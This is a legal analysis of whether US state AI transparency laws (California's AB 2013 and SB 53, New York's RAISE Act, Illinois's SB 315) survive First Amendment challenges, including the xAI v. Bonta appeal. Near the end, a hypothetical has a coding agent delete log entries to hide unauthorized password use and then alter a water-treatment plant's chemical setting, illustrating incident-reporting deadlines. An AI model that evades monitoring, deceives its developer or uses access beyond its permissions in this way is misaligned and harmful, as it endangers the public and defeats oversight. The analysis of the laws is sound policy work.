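Controversy around a subject also seems to matter less in the Second Circuit than in the Ninth. *CompassCare v. Hochul* (2025) concerned a New York law that protects workers from discrimination over their reproductive decisions. Employers had to describe workers' rights under the law in their handbooks. Some of the challengers were pregnancy centres opposed to abortion, but the court applied rational-basis review to the handbook rule because the notice only told workers about an existing law.

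A trial court has applied the circuit's approach to a disclosure law about algorithmic pricing. New York requires sellers who use a customer's personal data to set an individual price to say so next to the price. The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the required sentence made an ordinary practice sound sinister. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the suit in October 2025, finding the statement factual and uncontroversial. His ruling does not bind other judges, and the pricing disclosure is much simpler than a report on catastrophic risk.

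The Second Circuit limits *Zauderer* to information about a company's own products and services. In *Safelite Group v. Jepsen* (2014), Connecticut had barred an insurance-claims company from recommending its own repair shops unless it also named a competitor. Because the law required the company to name another business, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled against the state. That limit would not exclude a frontier developer's disclosures about its own model. X has sued over New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which copies much of AB 587, and the case could show whether courts in New York accept the Ninth Circuit's distinction between a company's policies and its opinions.

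The Seventh Circuit has said less about disclosure, and its leading case favours challengers. *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006) concerned an Illinois law that required shops to put a four-square-inch sticker reading "18" on any video game that met the state's definition of sexually explicit. The court held that the sticker, unlike a statement about whether a product contains a particular chemical, conveyed a subjective and highly controversial message. It applied strict scrutiny and struck the requirement down. A developer could argue that calling a model a catastrophic risk is a judgement of the same kind. Illinois would answer that its AI law lets the company make the assessment and choose the wording, while the shops had to apply the state's label to games they might have described differently.

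Illinois could get more help on the first choice, whether a report is commercial speech at all. In *Jordan v. Jewel Food Stores* (2014), the supermarket chain Jewel-Osco had run a page in a commemorative issue of *Sports Illustrated* congratulating Michael Jordan on entering the Basketball Hall of Fame. The page offered nothing for sale, but the Seventh Circuit held that it was commercial speech because its obvious purpose was to promote the brand. A safety framework can also reassure customers, and developers advertise their caution. But Jewel chose to publish its page, and Illinois would have to persuade the court that a document a company writes under threat of a penalty can be commercial speech in the same sense.

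## The first appellate test: xAI against California's training-data law

In *xAI v. Bonta*, a Ninth Circuit panel has to decide whether a developer's description of its training data is commercial speech and, if it is, which test California must pass. *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (Swift, 2026) calls the case the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court. The judges heard argument on November 18, 2026, and *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that they had not published a decision by November 28.

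### What the law requires and what developers posted

AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used to develop a generative AI system. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints the twelve topics the summary must cover, as listed in the trial judge's order. Developers must name the sources or owners of the datasets, say whether they bought or licensed them, and say whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent. They must describe the types of data and how much there is, though they may give general ranges for the amount. They must say whether the data includes personal information or aggregate consumer information, whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data, when they collected the data, and when they first used it. They must also explain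 how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose, and whether and why they cleaned or modified the data.

The list is not exhaustive, and the statute does not explain how detailed a high-level summary must be. It covers systems released since January 1, 2022, but exempts those used solely for security, aviation or defence. California would probably enforce the law through its general unfair-competition statute, and Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

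Developers have described their training data in general terms. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on one of her drawings might find a source to check in such a summary, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that Anthropic has also posted a summary.

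xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, but it also published a disclosure of its own, dated December 30. That document names broad groups of data, including public internet data and material from third parties. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company described this as a precaution that revealed no trade secrets, and said there was a material risk that California would find it insufficient. In practice, then, the two sides are mostly fighting over how much detail the state can demand. If California accepts what xAI has already posted, the company will have trouble showing a heavy burden, although it can still object to having to speak at all.

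### xAI's speech claim

xAI's motion devoted less than half as much space to speech as to trade secrets. The company argued that the law is content-based because it makes developers discuss particular subjects that they would rather not discuss. It cited *Riley*, *NIFLA* and the Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling for X Corp., and it was right about the default rule in those cases. But it did not explain why the summaries fell outside the category of commercial speech, and it cited neither *Central Hudson* nor *Zauderer*.

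xAI also accused California of viewpoint discrimination, partly because of the law's exemptions. It argued that the state had judged training data for military or aviation systems important enough to keep secret, but not data for a creative-writing model. Sokhansanj considers this argument weak because an exemption based on a system's purpose does not obviously favour any opinion. A developer of aircraft software can hold any political view and still qualify.

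xAI had more to work with when it turned to bias. A state Senate analysis said that transparency about training data would help "identify and mitigate biases", and it also contained a complaint about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". xAI argued that California was trying to influence what its models say by exposing what they learn from. It added that developers unsure of the law's reach might drop datasets that the state could consider biased. Unlike the Colorado law that xAI also challenged, AB 2013 does not require a developer to change anything, so any pressure would have to come from public reaction or from fear of enforcement.

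Finally, xAI argued that the law would fail even intermediate scrutiny because the summaries are useless to consumers, who care about how well a model performs. It said that only rivals would have the expertise to learn anything from the summaries, and that customers learn much more from model cards and outside tests. The company added that its own model cards include results on political bias and on whether the model gives wrong answers when asked to.

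This argument fits poorly with the trade-secret claim. xAI told the court that the differences between companies' models depend largely on the data each company has acquired. If so, information about the data should also help a sophisticated customer choose between models. A hospital buying a diagnostic system, for example, employs people who can understand a list of data sources. xAI's praise for model cards and outside testing could also be quoted against a developer that later challenges SB 53, since that law requires the kind of report xAI called more useful. A developer that publishes such a report voluntarily keeps the right to object to being forced to publish one, but it will find it harder to argue that nobody benefits.

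The trade-secret and vagueness claims affect the speech claim mainly through the question of how much detail a "high-level summary" must contain. A page of generalities would burden xAI only lightly, but the state would find it harder to show that consumers gain much. Consumers might learn more from a detailed inventory, but requiring one would strengthen xAI's argument that the state is demanding more than it needs.

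### Judge Bernal's order

Judge Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. As Sokhansanj and Arnold explain, he began with whether the required speech is commercial.

He relied partly on *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit considered an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report pricing information to a state agency, which publishes it unless it is a trade secret. The court recognized that the usual definition of commercial speech came from cases about voluntary advertising and is a poor fit for reports that the law compels companies to write. It treated such reports as commercial when they inform people about an actual or potential transaction.

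Bernal thought AB 2013 did that by helping people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's. He gave the example of someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data before relying on it. AB 2013 also covers hobbyists who give models away, and this reasoning would be harder to apply to them. But xAI brought its speech claim only on its own behalf, and it sells access to Grok.

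The bias argument did not persuade him. The "riddled" remark came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Nothing in the law required developers to discuss bias or threatened to censor a model because of its data. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically slanted, but he said they were entitled to do so.

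His answer addresses the law's text well but its history less completely. Regardless of who made the stronger remark, the Senate analysis listed identifying and mitigating bias among the benefits of disclosure. The better response may be that bias is often a technical defect. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit that supports California in the appeal, gives the example of a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes, which will predict weekend traffic badly.

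Bernal then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But he chose *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising, and no one had accused xAI of that. This is the weakest step in the order, because a trial judge in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's broader reading of *Zauderer* in *CTIA*.

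Under *Central Hudson*, he said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about a model's data to evaluate the model. But he left room for xAI to prove later that high-level summaries do little to help consumers make important decisions, or that the law demands more than transparency requires. He also noted that consumer curiosity alone is generally not a sufficient government interest, and that further litigation might show whether California had others.

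He concluded that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but not the likelihood required for a preliminary injunction. It fell short because he had so little evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. His ruling on vagueness had a similar basis. He found the list of topics fairly precise, noted that xAI used "dataset" easily throughout its own complaint, and declined to consider problems that might arise for systems xAI had not shown it had.

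But a thin record could also count against California. Under *Central Hudson* the government has to justify the law, and the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) that the government bears that burden even at the preliminary-injunction stage. *Ashcroft* applied strict scrutiny to a law on sexual material online, but its rule on who must produce evidence is not obviously limited to strict scrutiny. If Bernal was unsure whether the summaries help consumers, an appeals court could ask why that uncertainty counted against xAI rather than the state.

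### The appeal

xAI told the Ninth Circuit in May that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Its main argument was now that commercial speech means speech that does no more than propose a transaction. It said it had no economic motive to publish the summaries and would prefer not to. It also distinguished *Stolfi* as a case about reporting to the government, whereas AB 2013 makes a company address the public on its own website.

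California responded on July 15 that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It asked for the lenient test that Bernal had declined to apply. Its lawyers argued that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. They also returned to a subject Bernal had attributed to a supporter of the bill, saying the summaries help people work out where a system's biases and limitations come from.

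Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil-society groups, answered xAI's appeal point by point. On motive, it argued that drug makers do not want to list dangerous interactions and food companies do not want to advertise saturated fat, yet courts treat both disclosures as commercial speech. On *Stolfi*, it pointed out that Oregon's agency publishes what it receives. Both replies are persuasive, but a judge concerned about compelled speech may still distinguish between disclosure on an agency's website and disclosure on a company's own.

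The coalition also cited *Moody* against xAI's claim that the Supreme Court has confined *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements. In *Moody*, the Court told the lower courts to ask whether the Florida and Texas disclosure rules unduly burdened expression, and cited *Zauderer* for that question, even though the rules were not meant to correct advertisements. This was an instruction for later proceedings, not a holding, but it is hard to reconcile with xAI's reading.

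xAI's best textual argument concerns the two topics about purpose. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished a company's existing policies from its reasons for them, and AB 2013 requires a developer to explain how its data serves the system and why it cleaned the data. The coalition replied that there is no controversy about why developers clean data. That is too sweeping, because a developer may filter out text it considers hateful, and its explanation could easily become political. But in its trial-court motion xAI described cleaning as removing duplicate or incomplete entries, such as phone numbers without area codes. On that description, the company would be revealing nothing more than a technical procedure.

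In another brief, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, and several AI researchers argued that nobody can properly assess a generative model without basic facts about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). One of their examples was benchmark contamination, in which a model trains on the questions later used to test it and so scores better than it should. This answers xAI's claim that customers only need to know about performance, since a buyer can't trust a score without knowing whether the model trained on the test questions.

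Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes a brief from the institute, which usually defends speakers against the government. The institute argued for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and found no sign that AB 2013 unduly burdens xAI's speech. Its support for California suggests that people who value free speech can take either side in this dispute, since both sides claim to protect it, whether for the company or for its audience.

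Some of the benefits that California's supporters claim would require more detail than developers have published. The coalition argued that AB 2013 could reveal whether a company trained on datasets known to contain images of child sexual abuse, which researchers have found in several prominent datasets. A summary might reveal this if it names its datasets, but not if it refers only to "public internet data". A broad summary is also unlikely to expose benchmark contamination. If California relies on these benefits to defend the law, it will have to explain why the existing summaries comply, or else demand more detail and face a stronger objection from xAI.

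In a reply brief filed in September, xAI said that rivals could learn which data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cites Reuters. That power is hard to limit if anything a customer might care about counts as commercial speech. California can answer that all twelve topics concern the company's product and how the company made it. That limit would exclude its managers' political opinions, but the phrase "not limited to" in the statute makes the duty look broader than it probably is.

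### What the panel could decide

The panel is reviewing only the refusal to block the law while the case is pending. Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court, and AB 2013 remains in force. Since xAI brought its speech claim on its own behalf, an injunction based on that claim would directly protect only xAI. Other developers would be more interested in the reasoning, because a published opinion on the legal questions would bind federal trial judges in California, who would hear a challenge to SB 53.

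If the panel affirms under *Zauderer*, states in the Ninth Circuit could require developers to disclose basic facts about a model without much evidence that the public will act on them. The amount and type of training data would clearly qualify, and completed test results might too. Transformer reports that this outcome would protect disclosure frameworks already in force. That is probably right for their factual parts, but a decision about describing datasets would not settle whether a state can make a company publish its opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. Developers could also still argue under *Zauderer* that a particular duty was unduly burdensome.

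A ruling that AB 2013 likely satisfies *Central Hudson* would still be a victory for California, but states would have to do more to defend later laws. The Ninth Circuit applied the same test in November, when it let part of California's emissions reporting go ahead. That ruling undermines xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech, since an emissions report proposes no transaction. But the court had studies of whether such reporting works. For AI, a legislature would need evidence that disclosure helps customers or outside researchers, and would have to justify how much it required. Customers have clear reasons to want to know about personal information or copyrighted material, but California may find it harder to explain why anyone needs the date on which a developer first used a dataset.

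The emissions ruling could also help xAI. The court rejected supply-chain figures as too remote, and xAI could argue that facts about the owners and contents of data created by other people are similarly remote. The comparison is limited, since a developer chooses its training data but does not choose how its customers heat their buildings. It would matter more if California demanded a legal judgement about who owns every item in a dataset collected from the web.

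The judges could also affirm only because xAI has not shown how the law harms it. They might find that the company failed to identify what it would have to add to its December disclosure, and leave the choice of test for later. This ruling would change the law least. The case would return to Bernal, where xAI could try to prove that the summaries are useless, perhaps with customer surveys or testimony from buyers, and California would need its own evidence. Developers considering a challenge to SB 53 would learn to present specific documents and costs, but they would not know which test applied. If the panel ruled in an unpublished memorandum, the decision would not bind later Ninth Circuit panels.

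A reversal under strict scrutiny would be the most disruptive result. The panel would first have to hold that the summaries are not commercial speech. It could then treat confidential reporting to an agency, voluntary disclosure or independent testing as less restrictive alternatives and strike the law down on that basis. States would have to defend other laws requiring public AI disclosures under strict scrutiny unless they could distinguish those laws from California's. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's theory could also threaten financial, environmental and health disclosure requirements outside AI.

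The effect would depend on why California lost. Accepting xAI's narrow definition of commercial speech would put many ordinary product labels in doubt and would be hard to reconcile with *CTIA* and *Stolfi*. A panel generally cannot overrule an earlier one, so a broad reversal seems unlikely without a rehearing by a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges or a new Supreme Court decision. When the coalition filed its brief in July, the Supreme Court was considering an application to put *Stolfi* on hold. The panel could more easily object to the two topics about purpose. Legislators could then require a list of sources without the explanations.

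If the panel instead accepted the distinction between telling the public and reporting to the state, legislatures would have a reason to require disclosure to agencies rather than the public, favouring incident reports over model cards. Some confidential reporting requirements would still be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, given the Ninth Circuit's ruling on children's risk assessments.

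xAI could also win on trade secrets or vagueness without any ruling on speech. Transformer reports that this would probably pose less of a threat to other AI transparency laws. SB 53, for instance, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, while AB 2013 has no such provision. A legislature could respond to that kind of loss by adding a redaction clause or defining "high-level summary", and would not have to give up public disclosure.

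## Safety frameworks, model cards and incident reports, clause by clause

News reports up to early December 2026 mentioned no free-speech suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. Transformer treats the three laws as at risk only indirectly, through xAI's appeal. The technology industry is willing to sue over other disclosure rules. In November, NetChoice challenged New York's social media warning label law on First Amendment grounds (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*).

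Some frontier developers may have less reason to sue because they support these laws or helped shape them. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared template as the basis of a national standard. The Daily Herald reports that Illinois lawmakers amended their audit clause to meet concerns from Anthropic, among others. New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million before its law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster. But a developer that supports a law today could still challenge it after an enforcement action, and others never supported these laws. Until someone sues, we can only estimate how the clauses would fare from rulings on other disclosure laws.

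### Publishing a safety framework

The framework clause is nearly the same in all three states. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California version, which covers ten subjects. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when an assessment finds a danger, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside evaluators, industry standards, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance and updates to the framework. The last subject is the risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers.

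A challenger would compare the framework with the child-safety assessments that the Ninth Circuit blocked in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. In both laws, the legislature chose a danger and required companies to describe how they assess and reduce it. A developer that considers the risk of AI catastrophe overblown must still publish a document built around it. The framework is also harder to classify as commercial speech than a training-data summary is. A California State Assembly analysis described transparency under SB 53 as a means of ensuring safety and accountability, which is different from helping customers choose a product, and the framework covers internal use of models that the company may never sell.

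California would answer that most of the framework describes what the company already does, and that the Ninth Circuit's decision in *X Corp.* left open the possibility of requiring companies to disclose existing policies. It would add that the legislature also cited consumer protection and competition as reasons for the law. A bank choosing a model, for example, has an obvious interest in how the developer secures it.

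The definition of catastrophic risk also helps the state. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user. The second and third categories cover a model's actions, so the Ninth Circuit's concern about making companies assess harmful speech barely applies to them. It applies more to the weapons category, but the statutes exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, so a model that repeats a microbiology textbook does not create a catastrophic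 risk under them.

The basic duty to publish a framework therefore seems moderately exposed to a free-speech challenge in California, and less so in New York, where the Second Circuit reads *Zauderer* more broadly. But New York also requires more. California and Illinois make a company describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes it describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Under California's wording, a company that uses no outside evaluators could probably say so in a sentence. New York might demand more, and its new AI office can also add publication duties by rule.

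The weakest part of the clause requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. A justification consists entirely of reasons, which count as opinion under *X Corp.*, not as existing policy. For example, a company that dropped a promise of outside testing because its rivals had done the same would have to defend that choice in public.

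The state could cite a 2023 Fifth Circuit ruling on a federal rule that required companies to explain why they were buying back shares. The court found those explanations factual and uncontroversial, though it later threw out the rule on other grounds. Sokhansanj and Arnold list share buybacks among the subjects to which courts have applied *Zauderer*. The precedent helps the state, but weakening a safety promise is more likely to start a political argument than buying back shares. A court that agreed with the developer could strike down the duty to justify changes and leave the rest of the framework clause in place.

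### Following the framework

The duty to comply with the framework mostly regulates conduct. If a company states in its framework that it keeps unreleased weights on isolated servers, the state can penalise it for moving them elsewhere. The Supreme Court's decision in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) supports this kind of enforcement. Two Minnesota newspapers had named a political campaign worker as a source after promising not to. The Court let him recover damages for the broken promise, reasoning that the newspapers had imposed the restriction on themselves.

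A developer would reply that the newspapers made their promise freely, whereas SB 53 requires a company to write down its commitments and then makes them legally binding. It could add that the rule discourages candour, because a cautious lawyer will delete any ambitious sentence that could cost the company $1 million. That is a drawback of the policy, but it doesn't make server security a form of speech.

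The free-speech objection is stronger if a commitment governs the model's output. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit blocked a Florida rule that required social media companies to apply their own moderation standards consistently, because the rule interfered with their editorial judgement. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in *Moody*, so it is no longer binding. But a developer could still use its reasoning if the developer's framework promised that its model would refuse certain biology questions and the state sued over inconsistent refusals.

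Apart from such cases, the duty to comply is one of the duties least exposed to a free-speech challenge. It could survive even if courts struck down the duty to publish, since a company can follow a framework that it keeps private. The state would then have trouble checking compliance. New York's office could respond with a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks, an option the RAISE Act expressly mentions.

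### The report with each new model

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A model card with this information is enough. Companies already put most of it in their marketing, and a challenge to this requirement would probably fail under *Zauderer*. So would a challenge to the notices about whistleblower rights that California and Illinois require developers to give certain employees. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

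Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what other steps the developers took to follow the framework. Whether these duties survive a free-speech challenge could depend on how much opinion they require developers to express.

Suppose a developer asks its model 200 questions about producing a dangerous virus. The model answers 90 correctly, while a group of virologists averages 110. The company's framework calls for extra safeguards once a model matches the experts. A report on this test could contain three statements:

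- The model answered 90 questions correctly, and the virologists averaged 110.
- The model is below the company's threshold for extra safeguards.
- The model is unlikely to help anyone carry out an attack that kills many people.

The first statement is a fact about a completed test, like the figures on companies' own emissions that the Ninth Circuit in November allowed California to require. A challenger could say the score means little unless readers know who wrote the questions and how staff graded the answers. That is a fair criticism of many AI tests, but the company can describe its method alongside the score.

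The second statement applies a definition, so anyone who knows the score and the threshold can check it. The D.C. Circuit struck down a defined phrase in *National Association of Manufacturers*, but Congress had written that phrase and it implied moral guilt. A developer, by contrast, chooses both the threshold and the words it uses to report the result.

The third statement is a forecast that depends on how many people would attempt an attack, what else they would need, and how well the company's other safeguards would work. A 200-question test can't settle those matters, and reasonable experts could draw different conclusions from the same score. The statement resembles the predictions about climate risk that the Ninth Circuit blocked in the same November decision.

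It is unclear from the statutes whether a developer has to make the third statement. The reporting clause does not require a probability or an overall verdict, although a company that reports assessment results for "catastrophic risk" might seem to have to say whether the risk is foreseeable and material, because those words are part of the definition. The clause covers assessments that the company conducted under its own framework, and the framework clause lets the company choose the method. If the method consists of test scores and thresholds, the first two statements should be enough. A judge would also have reason to prefer this reading, since courts generally try to interpret a statute in a way that avoids a constitutional problem.

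Oddly, the narrow reading would give the more thoughtful developer the stronger free-speech claim. A developer whose framework calls for a careful overall judgement about danger would have to publish a summary of that judgement, while one that relied on a few simple tests would not.

A state can sometimes require companies to publish opinions. Public companies, for example, must estimate how much of the money their customers owe them will never be paid, and include the estimate in their published accounts. But accountants have established methods for making that estimate, and few people have a political interest in the result. There is no comparable method for forecasting AI catastrophe, and, as in the glyphosate case, the scientific dispute about such forecasts could be enough to rule out *Zauderer*.

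A duty to publish completed test results therefore seems only slightly to moderately vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. A state that required an overall forecast would probably lose in the Ninth Circuit and would have trouble in the Seventh, which has objected to labels that convey a subjective message. New York would have a better chance. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, which may help its case a little because scores and thresholds suit that format better than broad predictions do.

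### Own words, redactions and earlier publication

Developers choose their own words in all of these documents. After the Ninth Circuit's two 2024 rulings, that freedom helps the state defend these requirements mainly when the subject is factual, and much less when the company objects to giving an opinion at all.

The redaction clauses let a developer remove whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These clauses address much of xAI's objection to AB 2013 and reduce the burden that a court weighs under *Zauderer*. However, a developer can't redact a conclusion merely because it finds the conclusion embarrassing or thinks the state shouldn't have asked for it.

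The California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks as an industry best practice. That finding helps the states show that the burden is light, since a company that published a framework voluntarily last year will struggle to show that publishing one this year is unduly burdensome. But a challenger could cite the same finding to argue that voluntary disclosure works, and the Ninth Circuit suggested voluntary reporting as an alternative when it blocked California's rule on supply-chain emissions.

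The legislatures anticipated this argument and found that not all developers were giving consistent and sufficient information. But they named no developer that fell short, so the states would need to supply examples. The states could also point out that a company can weaken or withdraw a voluntary framework whenever competition makes it inconvenient.

### The outside audit in Illinois

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. A company that newly qualifies as a large developer has at least 90 days before the audit duty applies. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying,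 restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.

Hiring an auditor and giving it access to company files is conduct, so *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* gives Illinois a strong answer to a speech claim against those requirements. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the statute's section on frameworks and reporting, including whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe, so the audit involves less contested judgement than readers may expect from its name.

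The publication duty is more open to a free-speech challenge. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings on its own website. A developer could rely on *Pacific Gas & Electric*, the case about a utility's billing envelopes, to challenge this duty. The summary may be worse for the developer than the redacted copy, because the developer has to restate in its own voice criticisms that it may reject.

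Illinois would reply that the utility had to carry a rival's views on energy policy, whereas the audit concerns the developer's own compliance with the law. Some cities similarly make restaurants display their inspection grades. The developer can also publish a rebuttal on the same page.

But Illinois has a less restrictive alternative to making the developer post the audit findings. The statute already requires the developer to send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, so the state could post it on a government website, much as the Supreme Court suggested in *Riley*. That alternative would be a serious problem for Illinois under strict scrutiny but would matter little under *Zauderer*. The audit requirement should survive a First Amendment challenge, though the duty to post the findings is moderately vulnerable.

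### False statements about risk

All three state laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. These prohibitions, which restrict speech rather than compel it, also cover large developers' statements about whether they are following their frameworks.

The ban is easy to defend when it applies to a model card. If a company says it tested whether a model would help with nerve agents but ran no such test, it has given customers false information about a product, and false commercial speech gets no protection.

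However, the ban as written covers a chief executive's interviews, testimony to legislators and essays against regulation, as well as model cards and advertisements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having won military medals. Six justices agreed that a statement does not lose all protection just because it is false.

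A few weeks after a company's testers record worrying scores, one of its executives might tell a reporter that AI-made bioweapons are science fiction. The attorney general might call that misleading, while the executive would call it an opinion on a public controversy. The statutes exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere statement can still lead to a penalty if the attorney general persuades a court that it was unreasonable. That rule is normal for claims about a product but troubling for scientific predictions, because the state would be deciding which views about AI risk are reasonable.

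A court could limit the clause by borrowing a rule from securities law. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. Under a similar rule, the executive could go on calling the fears exaggerated, but could not imply that the company's tests had shown no cause for concern. A court would probably prefer this limit to striking down the whole clause, so a challenge to the clause on its face is unlikely to succeed. A company penalised for what its executive said in a policy debate, however, would have a good case.

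### Reports that only the government sees

The statutes require developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is tampering with or theft of model weights, resulting in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The third is loss of control over a model, resulting in death or injury. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

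| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| When the ordinary deadline starts to run | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it did | When the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
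| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Agencies' yearly summaries of incidents begin | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

Suppose that on Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer at a large developer finds gaps in the activity logs of a coding agent that the company uses internally. By 3 p.m. on Wednesday, investigators have worked out that the agent deleted the entries to hide its unauthorized use of passwords. No test had prompted this behavior, and the investigators conclude that the model is materially more dangerous than the company had thought.

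The company has until 3 p.m. on Saturday, March 6, to report to New York and Illinois. If it discovered the incident on Wednesday, its report to California is due by March 18. A cautious lawyer might count from Monday, when the gaps first appeared, which would move the deadlines up to Thursday, March 4, for New York and Illinois and to March 16 for California.

At 9 a.m. on Thursday, the investigators learn that the agent used one of the passwords to enter a water-treatment plant's control system and changed a chemical setting. The incident now poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction over the plant. The company doesn't have to send this first warning to the office that handles AI reports.

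The company then files its reports with the three states. Each report gives the date of the incident, a short and plain description of it, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can amend a report if it learns more.

These reports consist almost entirely of facts, such as which passwords the agent used, which entries it deleted and what it changed at the plant. Explaining why the event counts as a critical safety incident takes more judgement, because the company has to say why the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might object that this requirement forces it to accuse itself.

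Federal drug rules address that concern directly. Drug makers must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, but under the rules a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm. California and Illinois give AI developers no such assurance. New York comes closer, because the RAISE Act lets a large developer argue that someone or something else was responsible. None of the three statutes stops a company from saying in its report that it is filing as a precaution.

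Aviation law similarly requires aircraft operators to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately of an accident, and of certain serious incidents even if nobody was hurt, such as a fire during flight. Companies in these industries rarely argue that these reporting requirements violate the First Amendment.

The D.C. Circuit considered that argument in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), where an investment manager objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission which shares it held. The court rejected the claim as far as it concerned disclosure to the commission alone, because the public was not yet the audience. It compared the filing to the many other reports that government needs to do its essential work.

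A challenger in California would respond by citing *NetChoice v. Bonta*. The child-safety assessments in that case were also confidential, and an incident report, like those assessments, may not be commercial speech, since it doesn't help anyone decide what to buy. But confidentiality did not save the assessments because the main problem was that they made companies plan how to limit lawful material, which could affect what users saw even if no user read the assessments. A report that an AI agent tampered with a water supply has no comparable effect on what the company or its users can say.

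Incident-reporting requirements might survive even strict scrutiny. Often only the developer knows what happened, and confidential reporting is the kind of less restrictive alternative that a court might suggest to a state that demanded publication. California lost the 2021 case about charities' donors partly because it collected donor lists in bulk and hardly ever used them. The frontier laws, by contrast, require the agencies to review every incident report from a developer. Incident reporting is therefore the duty to speak that is least vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, apart from duties to disclose the simplest product facts.

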